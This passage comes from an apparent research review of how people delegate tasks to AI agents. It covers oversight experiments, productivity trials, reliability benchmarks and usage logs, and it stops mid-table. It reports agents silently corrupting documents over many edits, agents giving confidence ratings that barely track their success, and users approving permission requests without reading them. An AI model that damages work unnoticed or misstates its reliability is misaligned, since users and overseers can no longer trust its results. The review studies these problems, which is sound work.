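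People who could edit the plan also made it worse on average on all three tasks where it was already right. Success on the alarm task fell from 95% to 75% when people edited the plan and could not intervene later. He and colleagues found that approving actions during the run helped more consistently than editing the plan beforehand. Averaged over the six tasks, people who did both got 56% right, compared with 54% for the agent alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

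The gain was small, and editing made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, while approving actions took more effort. People who took part in either stage were also less confident about that stage than those who only watched, and their trust was no more accurate. People more familiar with automatic assistants trusted the agent more and were somewhat worse at telling its correct results from its wrong ones.

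He and colleagues treated trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake, which is too strict. The agent got the credit card task right 78% of the time despite its flawed plan, so the people who trusted that plan were mostly right to. The currency and trip tasks are better evidence of misplaced trust. Participants were managing invented money for a bonus of five pence per good plan or correct result, and might have read more carefully with their own savings at stake. A current model would make far fewer of these errors, but its users would get less practice at spotting them, and Bainbridge's work on control rooms suggests that people monitor a reliable system less well.

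### Felt speed and measured speed

Users can also misjudge how much time delegation saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. It involved 16 programmers who had each worked for about five years on a large open-source project, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The programmers listed 246 real tasks that their projects needed, averaging two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent.

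The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively. The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would be long and which short, but they misjudged the effect of AI.

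Becker and colleagues reviewed screen recordings of 74 tasks to see how programmers spent their time. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output, reviewing it and sitting idle. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work took 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%. They accepted less than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had made major changes to the code.

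If the recorded tasks were typical, reviewing and cleaning up took about 11 of those 119 minutes, and this was only one of several changes in how the programmers spent their time. Becker and colleagues thought five things probably contributed to the slowdown, including the programmers' deep knowledge of their own projects, which left the AI less to add. They warned that the result might not hold for new or unfamiliar software.

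Some of the programmers found working with AI less tiring, which may be why it felt faster. Similarly, the students who ran the website clicked less but did not finish sooner. People may judge how long a task takes by how much effort it requires.

The slowdown finding is out of date. METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, ten programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time and 47 new ones took 4% less, though the uncertainty range of both estimates extends to 9% more time. METR considers the estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The cut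 in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made programmers choosier about tasks.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated that AI saved 6% of programmers' time overall and 12% on tasks they had expected it to shorten substantially. So their expectations, though too high, helped identify the tasks where AI was more useful.

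Agents also make time harder to measure. Programmers who used them told METR that they often worked on something unrelated while the agent ran, and had trouble saying how long each task had taken. A task can take longer from start to finish but need less of a person's attention. Researchers who time one task at a time will miss that benefit, and may also miss the effort of resuming a half-forgotten task after the agent finishes.

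People's estimates of how much AI speeds them up have grown much faster than the measured speedups. In a METR survey published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR suspects that such answers are too high. Its own staff reported the smallest increase in the value of their work of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed.

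### How closely people check

The programmers in METR's first trial had a strong reason to check the AI's work because other people on their projects would usually review the code before accepting it. Many people in other experiments checked far less.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which programmers wrote some code themselves, generated some with AI, and later looked for faults in it. Ten said they had checked the generated code only superficially. One summed up the method as "tests pass, zap, done." Programmers generally said they understood the generated code less well than their own. Some found it harder to follow than AI-written code they had never seen before.

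Other programmers also delegate the checking. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of developers working with coding agents, found that the types of developers who most often asked the agent to verify its work spent the least time running tests themselves. The sample was small, so the pattern needs confirming.

Agents often write tests along with the code, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that this moves the user's work without reducing it, because the user now has to check whether the tests match what they wanted. In the shopkeeper's case, a test built on the system's own definition of a duplicate would pass even though the system had deleted two real customers.

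These findings complicate the theory's prediction. The theory describes how much effort a user needs to judge a result, but users don't have to make that effort. When checking is hard, many people check less, so the difficulty may show up later, as a fault that nobody noticed or work that its owner can't explain, rather than as extra time.

### Explaining delegated work

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested how well people understood what they had delegated. They gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web game, a version of noughts and crosses on a 5 × 5 board with two moves per turn. Half had an agent that edited their files and let them accept or reject each change. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their files and supplied only general snippets of five lines or fewer, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.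 The students didn't know they would be asked questions afterwards.

The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but then scored much lower on 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what a particular piece was for. Beginners with the agent produced games as good as those of more skilled students but understood them less, so a teacher or employer could not have told the two groups apart from the finished games alone.

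The students in the agent group just copied the requirements from the task description in 79% of their prompts. Students who restated a requirement in technical terms, for example by saying which page element should show a message, later understood their code best. Restating the requirement made them work out part of the solution, so some of the effort people save by stating only a goal may be useful.

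Students who reviewed changes carefully scored higher than those who did not, but still below the average of the students who had used the chatbot. The seven who accepted changes one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, while the six who let changes through by typing their next prompt answered 62%. This comparison is only suggestive, because the groups were small and the careful reviewers knew more about web programming at the start.

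Students who used the agent reported a weaker understanding of their code but still preferred the agent. One wrote, "I didn't have to think at all." Students who used the chatbot also wanted an agent for future tasks, rating their preference for one at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for the chatbot. Most students in both groups liked the idea of being able to switch between the two.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied how programmers learn a skill that carries over to other work, which is different from understanding their own code. In this trial for Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, 52 programmers used Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. Half could ask GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, questions in a chat window, and half had only web search and the written documentation. After two tasks they took a quiz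 without help.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be chance. Anthropic pointed out that people need such skills to catch errors and oversee AI systems. Bainbridge had the same worry about plant operators.

Programmers who asked the assistant to explain concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The programmers chose their own approach, so the more motivated ones may have chosen to ask for explanations. The trial also measured learning within a single session, so it can't show whether people who delegate for years lose skills they already have.

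*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar effect outside programming. People solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, then alone again. When the researchers made help easier to get, people asked for it more often, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Struggling participants may have asked more, so this is weaker evidence that asking caused the poor results than a trial that randomly assigned help would provide.

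According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled studies have repeatedly found that people perform better with AI but do no better, or do worse, when they later work without it. The outcome varies substantially with how the interaction is designed. The paper does not conclude that AI is eroding learning at scale, because controlled studies are too small to show that and the data companies collect on AI use do not measure learning.

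### Taking a task back

In the second part of their experiment, Balepur and colleagues took the agent away and gave all the students 20 minutes to extend the game they had just submitted, using the chatbot. The students had to add a reset button, coloured symbols and a new way to win. Those who had used the agent started with better code but did not do much better on the extension. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the agent users did worse. Their better starting code had roughly made up for their poorer understanding.

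Ballas and colleagues studied a faster version of this problem in a simulated cockpit. Only people who had both the picture and the touchscreen avoided a slow start, or "automation deficit", when they resumed the task. The difference between the interfaces was statistically significant among the 12 people tested again four months later, and the first session, with all 20 people, gave similar results.

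Their questionnaire suggests why the picture helped. The number of events always rose shortly before the computer handed the task back. People with the picture noticed this pattern and felt able to anticipate the handover, while people with the table of figures did not, although both displays showed the same events at the same moments. People with the table had to compare numbers to notice changes, and accuracy was lowest on the decisions that required this. The operator with the water gauge had the same difficulty.

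The theory left open whether a good display can restore the judgement that people lose when they stop doing the work themselves. The cockpit results are encouraging, since a display in the user's own terms kept people ready to resume the work. The game results are less encouraging, since the agent showed students every change and summarised what it had done, but they still understood less than students who had written their own code.

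The difference may lie in what people knew beforehand. The cockpit participants had practised marking aircraft by hand and went back to it throughout the session, and fixed rules determined which aircraft counted as hostile. The students with the agent had never written the game, so they had no earlier understanding to update. If so, a display can help people keep track of a job they already know, but it helps much less if they have never done it. Both experiments were small, and they differed in too many other ways to show whether this explanation is right.

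A direct test would have some people sketch their own solution before reading the system's, then count how many of its faults each group found. None of these experiments did that. The nearest evidence is in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, where five programmers said that mistakes they had made while writing code had shown them where to look for faults.

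## Tests of how predictably AI systems carry out a stated goal

People judge how predictable a system is from the few results they happen to get, but researchers can run a model on the same request many times, without users, and measure how much the results vary. They repeat the request word for word, reword it, leave out details, or spread the requirements over several messages. Most of these tests use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method.

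A result can surprise a user for three reasons, each with its own remedy. For example, an airline passenger might ask an AI agent, "Can I get a refund for my flight to Lisbon?"

| Source of surprise | What happens to the passenger | How to test for it | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness in the output | The agent approves the refund but would refuse the same request an hour later | Repeat the identical request | More stable software, or fixed rules for the decision |
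| A detail the request left open | The agent pays with a voucher, and the passenger wanted cash | Leave out a requirement and count how often the system meets it anyway | Stating the detail, or a question from the agent |
| A mistake | The rules allow €210, and the agent pays €180 | Compare the result with a known right answer | A better model, or a check |

### Repeating and rewording a request

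*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One benchmark had 165 general tasks involving web searches and files, and the other had 26 airline customer-service tasks, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. The agents attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, to zero wherever the model allowed it.

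The results still varied. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. Chatbots normally run at a higher temperature, so their users may see more variation than the researchers did.

An agent's consistency on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which it succeeds. An agent that succeeds in all five of five runs, or fails in all five, scores 1. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Average consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers models up to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The four most accurate agents solved between 75% and 80% of tasks and scored between 0.81 and 0.87. An agent would score 0.85 if, for example, it split four to one on 23% of the tasks and got the same outcome every time on the rest. Some lower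 figures still in circulation come from the first version of the paper, which used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with a mixed outcome.

The least accurate agent solved only 17% of tasks but scored 0.80 for consistency because it usually failed the same ones. A high score for consistent failure makes sense because people can learn to avoid a task that always fails, but they can't plan around one that works three times out of five.

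A coding test from September 2026 suggests that randomness matters less once a model is strong. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 three attempts at each of 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. It succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs and solved 20 of the tasks at least once. The one task it never solved accounts for three of the five failures, so at most two tasks had mixed results. A model that nearly always succeeds has little room to vary. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but say that agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks.

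Rewording the tasks reduced the agents' success more than the researchers expected. They used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each task, and the agents' success rate on the paraphrases was 0.76 to 0.96 times their rate on the original wording. At a ratio of 0.84, an agent that solves 75 tasks in the original wording solves about 63 in the new one. Simulated server failures and changed data formats hardly affected the best agents. Some of the drop may occur because the paraphrases shift the meaning a little. Still, users can ask to cancel a subscription in dozens of ways, where a menu has one label, and they can't know which wording works best.

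Erratic agents would be easier to use if they warned users about bad results. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after every task, then calculated how often a task it had solved got a higher rating than one it had failed. Random ratings would score 50%. The agents scored between 54% and 75%. The most accurate agent, which solved 80% of its tasks, scored only 54%, so its ratings were almost no help in choosing which results to check.

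### Leaving out details

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 20 requirements that people might plausibly have for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. The travel adviser, for example, was required to warn about the weather. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements for its task. The researchers checked the output with scripts and with a second model, which agreed with human judges about 96% of the time.

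When a prompt left out a requirement, the rate at which the models met it fell by an average of 22.6%. Still, in 41% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was highest, at 71%, for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, and was 23% for requirements that apply only in some situations, like the weather warning. The strongest model, OpenAI's o3-mini, filled in about a fifth more of the gaps than the weakest. All three models are now old, and current ones probably fill in more.

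This improvement has a limit. Suppose that 70 of every 100 people who type "plan a week in China for July" want the famous sights and 30 want quiet countryside. A system that receives only that sentence and returns one plan can satisfy at most 70 of them, however capable it is. To do better, it could ask what the person wants, check a record of their earlier trips, or offer two plans. Even that may not be enough for people who haven't decided what they want.

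When a model is updated, the choices it makes about details the user left open can also change without notice. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of models and found that performance fell by more than 20% on about 6% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. GPT-4o, for example, became 48% less likely to produce skimmable text between its May and August 2024 versions. According to *GUIDE*, designers whose products generate their own screens can review only samples, which may differ from the screens users later get.

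As the prompts listed more requirements, the models' success at meeting them fell by up to 19%. Searching automatically for the requirements worth stating, and leaving out those the model would meet anyway, worked better than stating everything.

Models in late 2026 still find it hard to follow a long list of rules. In one benchmark on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, agents must follow long written policies, like those in a company handbook. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 52.3%, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 47.1%. Surge AI sells training data to AI developers, so it has some interest in tests that models fail, and the tasks may be hard for reasons other than the length of the policy. Still, users can't yet assume that an agent will follow every rule they give it, even when the rules are clear.

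### Spreading the requirements over a conversation

Many people state a goal roughly and add details later, as Nielsen wanted to do when he disliked the space suits. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much harder this makes the task for a model. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a small model playing the user revealed at most one piece per message.

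One test instruction is a school arithmetic problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. When the problem is divided across several messages, the first asks only how long it will take before Jay is ready, and the melting may not come up until the last message. A model that has already answered "three hours" then has to change its answer.

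The study tested 15 models, ten times on each instruction, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. When all the pieces of an instruction came in a single message, the models scored about 95% as well as they did on the original instruction. When the pieces came one at a time, scores fell by 39% on average, and every model did worse on every task. The best runs were only 16% worse than with the original instruction, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The models could often still solve the problem, but nobody could predict whether they would on a given run. Splitting an instruction across two messages was enough to cause the effect. With the temperature set to zero, the gap between the best and worst runs was still around 30 points.

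Laban and colleagues attributed the losses partly to models answering too early. The models filled in missing details with assumptions, produced a full solution, and then relied on it even after the user had supplied the correct details.

These models are out of date, but newer ones show the same weakness to a lesser degree. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test in September 2026 with five models. When the requirements came in pieces, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, and 0.193 for GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete instructions but did not have the smallest loss, so a model's success with a complete request does not reliably predict its success in a conversation.

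Developers can probably fix much of this. According to *Found in Conversation* (2026), training a model to wait for the details, and then to answer as it would have answered the complete instruction, can largely close the gap. The results come from simulated conversations with five models, including small ones. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which tested assistants that could look up documents, 41% of replies asked the user for clarification and 44% attempted an answer.

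By the last message the user has supplied every detail, so a wrong final answer here is a mistake, even though it arose from a detail that was missing earlier. Training can therefore help, but it can't do the same when the user never supplies the detail, as with the traveller who never mentions the countryside.

### Errors over twenty steps

Delegated jobs often take many steps, and small error rates compound. If a system handles each step correctly 99% of the time and errors are independent, it finishes 20 steps without a mistake about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), so almost one in five 20-step jobs contains an error.

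| Correct on each step | 20 steps without error | 100 steps without error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Partly because of figures like these, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, think that agents acting alone in high-stakes work need to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate before people can ignore how unpredictably they fail. They expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before. They concede that reliability would reach 100% within three years if it kept rising in a straight line, but they doubt that it will.

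Real errors may not be independent. A system that misunderstands "duplicate" at the start of a job will make the same kind of error throughout the list. Later steps also build on earlier ones, and a damaged file is harder to edit. Li and colleagues found evidence that errors were linked in the conversations they studied. They took 157 conversations that had ended in failure, replaced one of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and reran the rest. In 48% of the conversations, at least one such replacement led to success. Some of these successes were probably luck, since the researchers had picked failed conversations and tried several replacements in each.

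The share of jobs completed perfectly depends on how errors are distributed as well as how often they occur. Suppose a system gets 99% of steps right in 20-step jobs. If errors are independent, about 82% of jobs are perfect. If all the errors fall in one job out of 100, which the system gets entirely wrong, 99% are perfect. If no job contains more than one error, 80% are perfect. Independent errors therefore produce close to the largest possible number of flawed jobs, while clustered errors produce fewer flawed jobs with much more damage in each.

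### Documents after many edits

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), from Microsoft Research, tests AI systems on long delegated work. The researchers collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation, and paired every editing task with its reverse. For example, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one list in date order. A perfect system would return the original document, so the researchers could measure damage without writing reference answers. Each run had ten such round trips, or 20 edits, with no person checking in between.

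The 19 models lost about half of the content on average. The table shows the three best. A severe failure is a round trip that lost at least 10 points out of 100. The last column gives the share of runs that would have had a severe failure if each round trip had independently had the same risk as the first.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a severe failure | Share expected if independent |
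|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% | 49% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% | 77% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% | 78% |

Severe failures were concentrated in fewer runs than they would have been if errors were independent. Some documents are probably harder than others, and because the tasks repeat within a run, a model that completed them all once could often do so again. These few large failures caused about 80% of the total damage. A user may therefore see several documents come back intact, conclude that the system is safe, and then lose a quarter of the next document in a single edit.

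Short trials can also mislead people by hiding differences between models. After two edits, GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91, but after 20, GPT 5 had fallen to 48 and Kimi K2.5 to 64. Scores were also lower for longer documents. GPT 5.4 ended at 91 with documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and at 60 with documents ten times as long.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly introduced errors into it, which are harder for a user to find. A cook who counts the ingredients in a recipe will notice if one is missing, but not if 200 grams of butter have become 800.

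Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test and points out that commercial products can reduce the damage with checks and specialised tools. This is plausible, although the basic tools that Laban and colleagues gave four of the models lowered their scores by six points on average. Losses in Python code were under 1%. The scores are also getting old, since GPT 5.4 dates from March 2026 and OpenAI's models had risen from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months before that.

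Tests from the autumn of 2026 show that agents still damage files or leave them unfinished, though none of these tests repeats the 20 edits. In *WordInferBench* (2026), some agents changed the raw code inside a Word file instead of using Word's programming interface. Word may then reject the file or silently drop the changes. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) examines how well systems preserve the rest of an Office file during an edit. OpenAI's Codex scored 90 out of 100 on each of its first four easy tasks but passed none of them under the strict check.

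Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, which holds Google's results from November 2026 on 30 programming tasks, lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 first. It finished 40% of the tasks, and its average run got 81% of the way. If finished tasks count as 100%, the unfinished ones were about two-thirds complete on average. A partly finished task can take up more of a user's time than a plain failure, because the user first has to find out what is missing.

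### Who decides what counts as right

A benchmark needs a right answer, which its designer chooses in place of the user. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers and ambiguous wording. The agents were more accurate on the 26 tasks than on the full set, and their confidence matched their results better, because some good answers to the faulty tasks had been marked wrong. An ambiguous task leaves a detail open, and the benchmark accepts only its designer's reading.

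The requirements in the test of unstated details have a similar weakness. Yang and colleagues kept a requirement if at least one of three people thought it important, so a real traveller might not care if the weather warning were left out.

Simulated users also behave differently from real ones. The model that played the user in the divided conversations eventually supplied every detail, and it was meant to reveal the instruction piece by piece, not to dispute bad answers. Laban and Hayashi's team think that real conversations probably go worse, since people forget details and wander off the subject. But a real user who saw the answer "three hours" might also reply that the snowballs are melting, which would help. The simulation can't show which effect is larger.

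Microsoft says its measure of damage to documents did not include task completion or user satisfaction. A charity's treasurer might be happy with accounts missing a few old notes but unhappy with accounts that came back intact but sorted into categories the charity never uses.

Variation is sometimes desirable. Rabanser and colleagues note that a brainstorming tool should give different ideas each time. A system can also get a perfect score for consistency without doing what the user wants, for example by ending every retirement toast with the same joke when the speaker would rather end with thanks.

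## Usage logs, complaints and surveys

In everyday use, people decide for themselves what to hand over to AI agents, how closely to watch and when to step in, whereas researchers choose the tasks in experiments and benchmarks. AI companies record some of these decisions in usage logs, users complain in public when an agent disappoints them, and researchers ask users about their experiences. Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell AI, and most of it concerns programmers, who adopted agents before other professions did.

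### Handing over whole tasks

Anthropic uses a Claude model to sort samples of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat website, by how the user works with Claude. This lets researchers count each type without reading the conversations. In a "directive" conversation, the user gives Claude a task, which Claude completes with little back-and-forth. This is close to what Nielsen meant by stating an outcome. In the other types, the user sends corrections, refines a piece of work with Claude over several rounds, asks for an explanation, or asks for comments on their own work.

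Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, found that directive conversations rose from 27% of the total at the start of 2025 to 39% that August. They had switched to a newer model to classify the conversations, but when they reclassified the August ones with the older model, they still found a smaller rise. They could not tell whether the rise came from better models, people's growing trust in them, or a change in who was using them.

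Anthropic (2026) reported in January that the share had fallen back to 32% by November 2025. Its researchers still thought the long-term trend was towards more delegation, but they thought the August figure had exaggerated its speed. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study of complaints about agents, cites the earlier rise but not the later fall. It uses the rise as evidence about Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming, although the figures come from the chat website.

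A chat website's logs also miss people who delegate in other products. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares how people produce the same kinds of output in different products. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article in the chat window or in Cowork, an agent for office work, had 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained one prompt.

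The June report also scores how much each conversation leaves to Claude's judgement, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than the others. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more when doing the same kind of work, and the rest because they produced different things. When the same model did the work, the gap was still 0.26 points. The product's design therefore seems to affect how much people delegate, although people who want to send one prompt and walk away may also choose Claude Code for that reason.

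OpenAI has similar data on Codex, its agent for programming and office work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares three groups of people who use ChatGPT, Codex or both.

| Group, June 2026 | Used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of the text produced |
|---|---|---|
| People with personal accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| People with accounts through an organisation | 17.3% | 63.3% |
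| OpenAI's own staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

The last column exaggerates the shift, because an agent produces far more text per request than a chatbot does. Using Codex also doesn't always mean delegating. In one week of June, about 60% of exchanges with Codex involved an outside tool, such as a program that runs code, compared with 22% of exchanges with ChatGPT. OpenAI's staff are a poor guide to other workplaces, since they can use the system without limit and swap advice with the people who build it. Johnston and colleagues use them to show what use might look like once obstacles such as usage limits and a lack of expert advice disappear.

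Users are also requesting larger jobs. In the first half of 2026, the number of people using Codex each week rose more than fivefold, and the share of individual users who requested at least one job that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. The job lengths are a model's estimates of how long a person would need, and they don't measure whether users got what they asked for.

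### Who makes the decisions

Nielsen wrote that intent-based outcome specification reverses the locus of control. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates how control was divided between users and Claude in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions concerned what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions concerned which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

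On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. The planning decisions they gave up are easier to overlook, and can include deciding that the work is done. These shares count all decisions equally, so choosing a file counts as much as leaving out a feature. A model reading the session may also not list a decision that nobody mentioned, such as what the shopkeeper's system treated as a duplicate.

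Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average. It took about eight when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

People who knew more about the task got more work out of each prompt. The model rated users from novice to expert on the task at hand, not on programming in general. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can tell Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce. A novice's prompt typically led to five actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Ding's experienced data analysts also got better results by asking precisely. Asking precisely works well with leaving much of the work to the system.

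Users with more expertise also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as successful if it showed evidence such as passing tests or explicit confirmation from the user. Novices' sessions succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working grasp of the subject seems to be enough to get most of the benefit.

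One weakness of the ratings is that the model judged expertise and success from the same conversations. It judged expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user, so a person whose session went badly for some other reason may have looked like a novice. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject, which rules out some explanations but not this one.

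### Approving, interrupting and undoing

Claude Code normally asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can turn these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the point where Claude stops. Anthropic's explanation for both increases is that beginners who approve every action have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In its view, good oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, not approving each step.

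The explanation is plausible, but the figures also fit other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder jobs, which need more correction no matter how closely anyone watches. Claude Code asks for permission by default, and some people may take a while to find the setting that changes this. The group with 750 sessions is also unusual. The analysis covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and was published five months later, so this group must have averaged about five sessions a day.

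Approvals are even harder to interpret. Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which also describes "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether users read every request and rejected the 7% they found wrong, or approved many without reading them. If an agent proposes something harmful once in 1,000 requests, a user who approves everything unread makes the right choice 99.9% of the time, and the log shows no problem until the harmful request arrives.

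Approving an action also differs from accepting its result. A person may let an agent write without restriction and then discard most of what it produces, as the programmers in METR's first trial did with the AI's suggestions.

Interruptions seem to be better evidence of control, since interrupting requires some attention, but people interrupt for many reasons. A model sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user already had enough help to go on alone, and in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves. In 5%, they had changed their mind about what they wanted. A correction may be a sign of good supervision, but it may also mean that the original request left something out.

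Some logs also record what people do with finished work. *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of sessions between programmers and coding agents, distinguishes three kinds of "pushback". In a correction, the user supplies missing information or changes the approach. In a rejection, they undo or refuse the agent's work. In a failure report, they tell the agent that something is broken. In one session, the agent kept changing the wrong setting for an animation despite repeated corrections, and the user did not get the animation right even with every means of control that the log can record.

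Outside researchers can read these sessions, unlike the companies' own logs. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines sessions from the April version of the collection with chat histories that programmers stored in public code projects, 20,574 sessions in all. But people who publish their conversations with an agent may have less to hide, or work more carefully, than people who keep them private.

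| What the log records | If the user is in control | If the user is not |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs without asking | They have limited what it can reach and will check the result | They got tired of clicking |
| The user approves each action | They read the requests | They click without reading |
| The user interrupts | They caught a mistake early | The agent was stuck, or the request was unclear |
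| The user undoes the work | They found the fault | They found it only after the agent had spent an hour on it |
| None of these | The result was right | Nobody noticed that it was wrong |

The last row is the most difficult case for measuring control from logs. If the shopkeeper had used an agent and looked only at the total of 376, the log would have shown a short, smooth session with no complaints.

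The agent can also return control to the user. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that it stopped itself more often than people interrupted it. In a sample of these stops, it offered the user a choice of approaches in 35%, asked about a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and sought approval before acting in 11%. Such questions address underspecification directly if they come at the right moment, but Anthropic concedes that Claude may ask needless questions and fail to ask necessary ones.

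People supervise less closely as tasks get harder. Anthropic examined actions by agents that other companies had built on its models and found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. About 8,000 of the nearly one million actions sampled (0.8%) seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though the model that classified the actions could not always distinguish real ones from tests.

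### What people complain about

Mittal and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and Georgia Tech, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums about AI tools and agents, dated from January 2025 to June 2026. They looked for "delegation failures" that users had noticed and cared about enough to describe. In a delegation failure, an agent carries out a task in a way that departs from what the user expected. The researchers excluded cases where the system could not do the job, such as a coding problem it failed to solve, as well as slow or broken services and general complaints.

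To build their categories, the researchers first read posts until they had 120 that described such failures. They then had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, search larger and larger samples for kinds of failure they had missed, and reviewed its suggestions by hand. This added six categories, bringing the total to 23, in seven groups. A classifier built on the same model then checked all the posts and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of them (2.7%).

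| Group | Share of failures | Example from a post |
|---|---|---|
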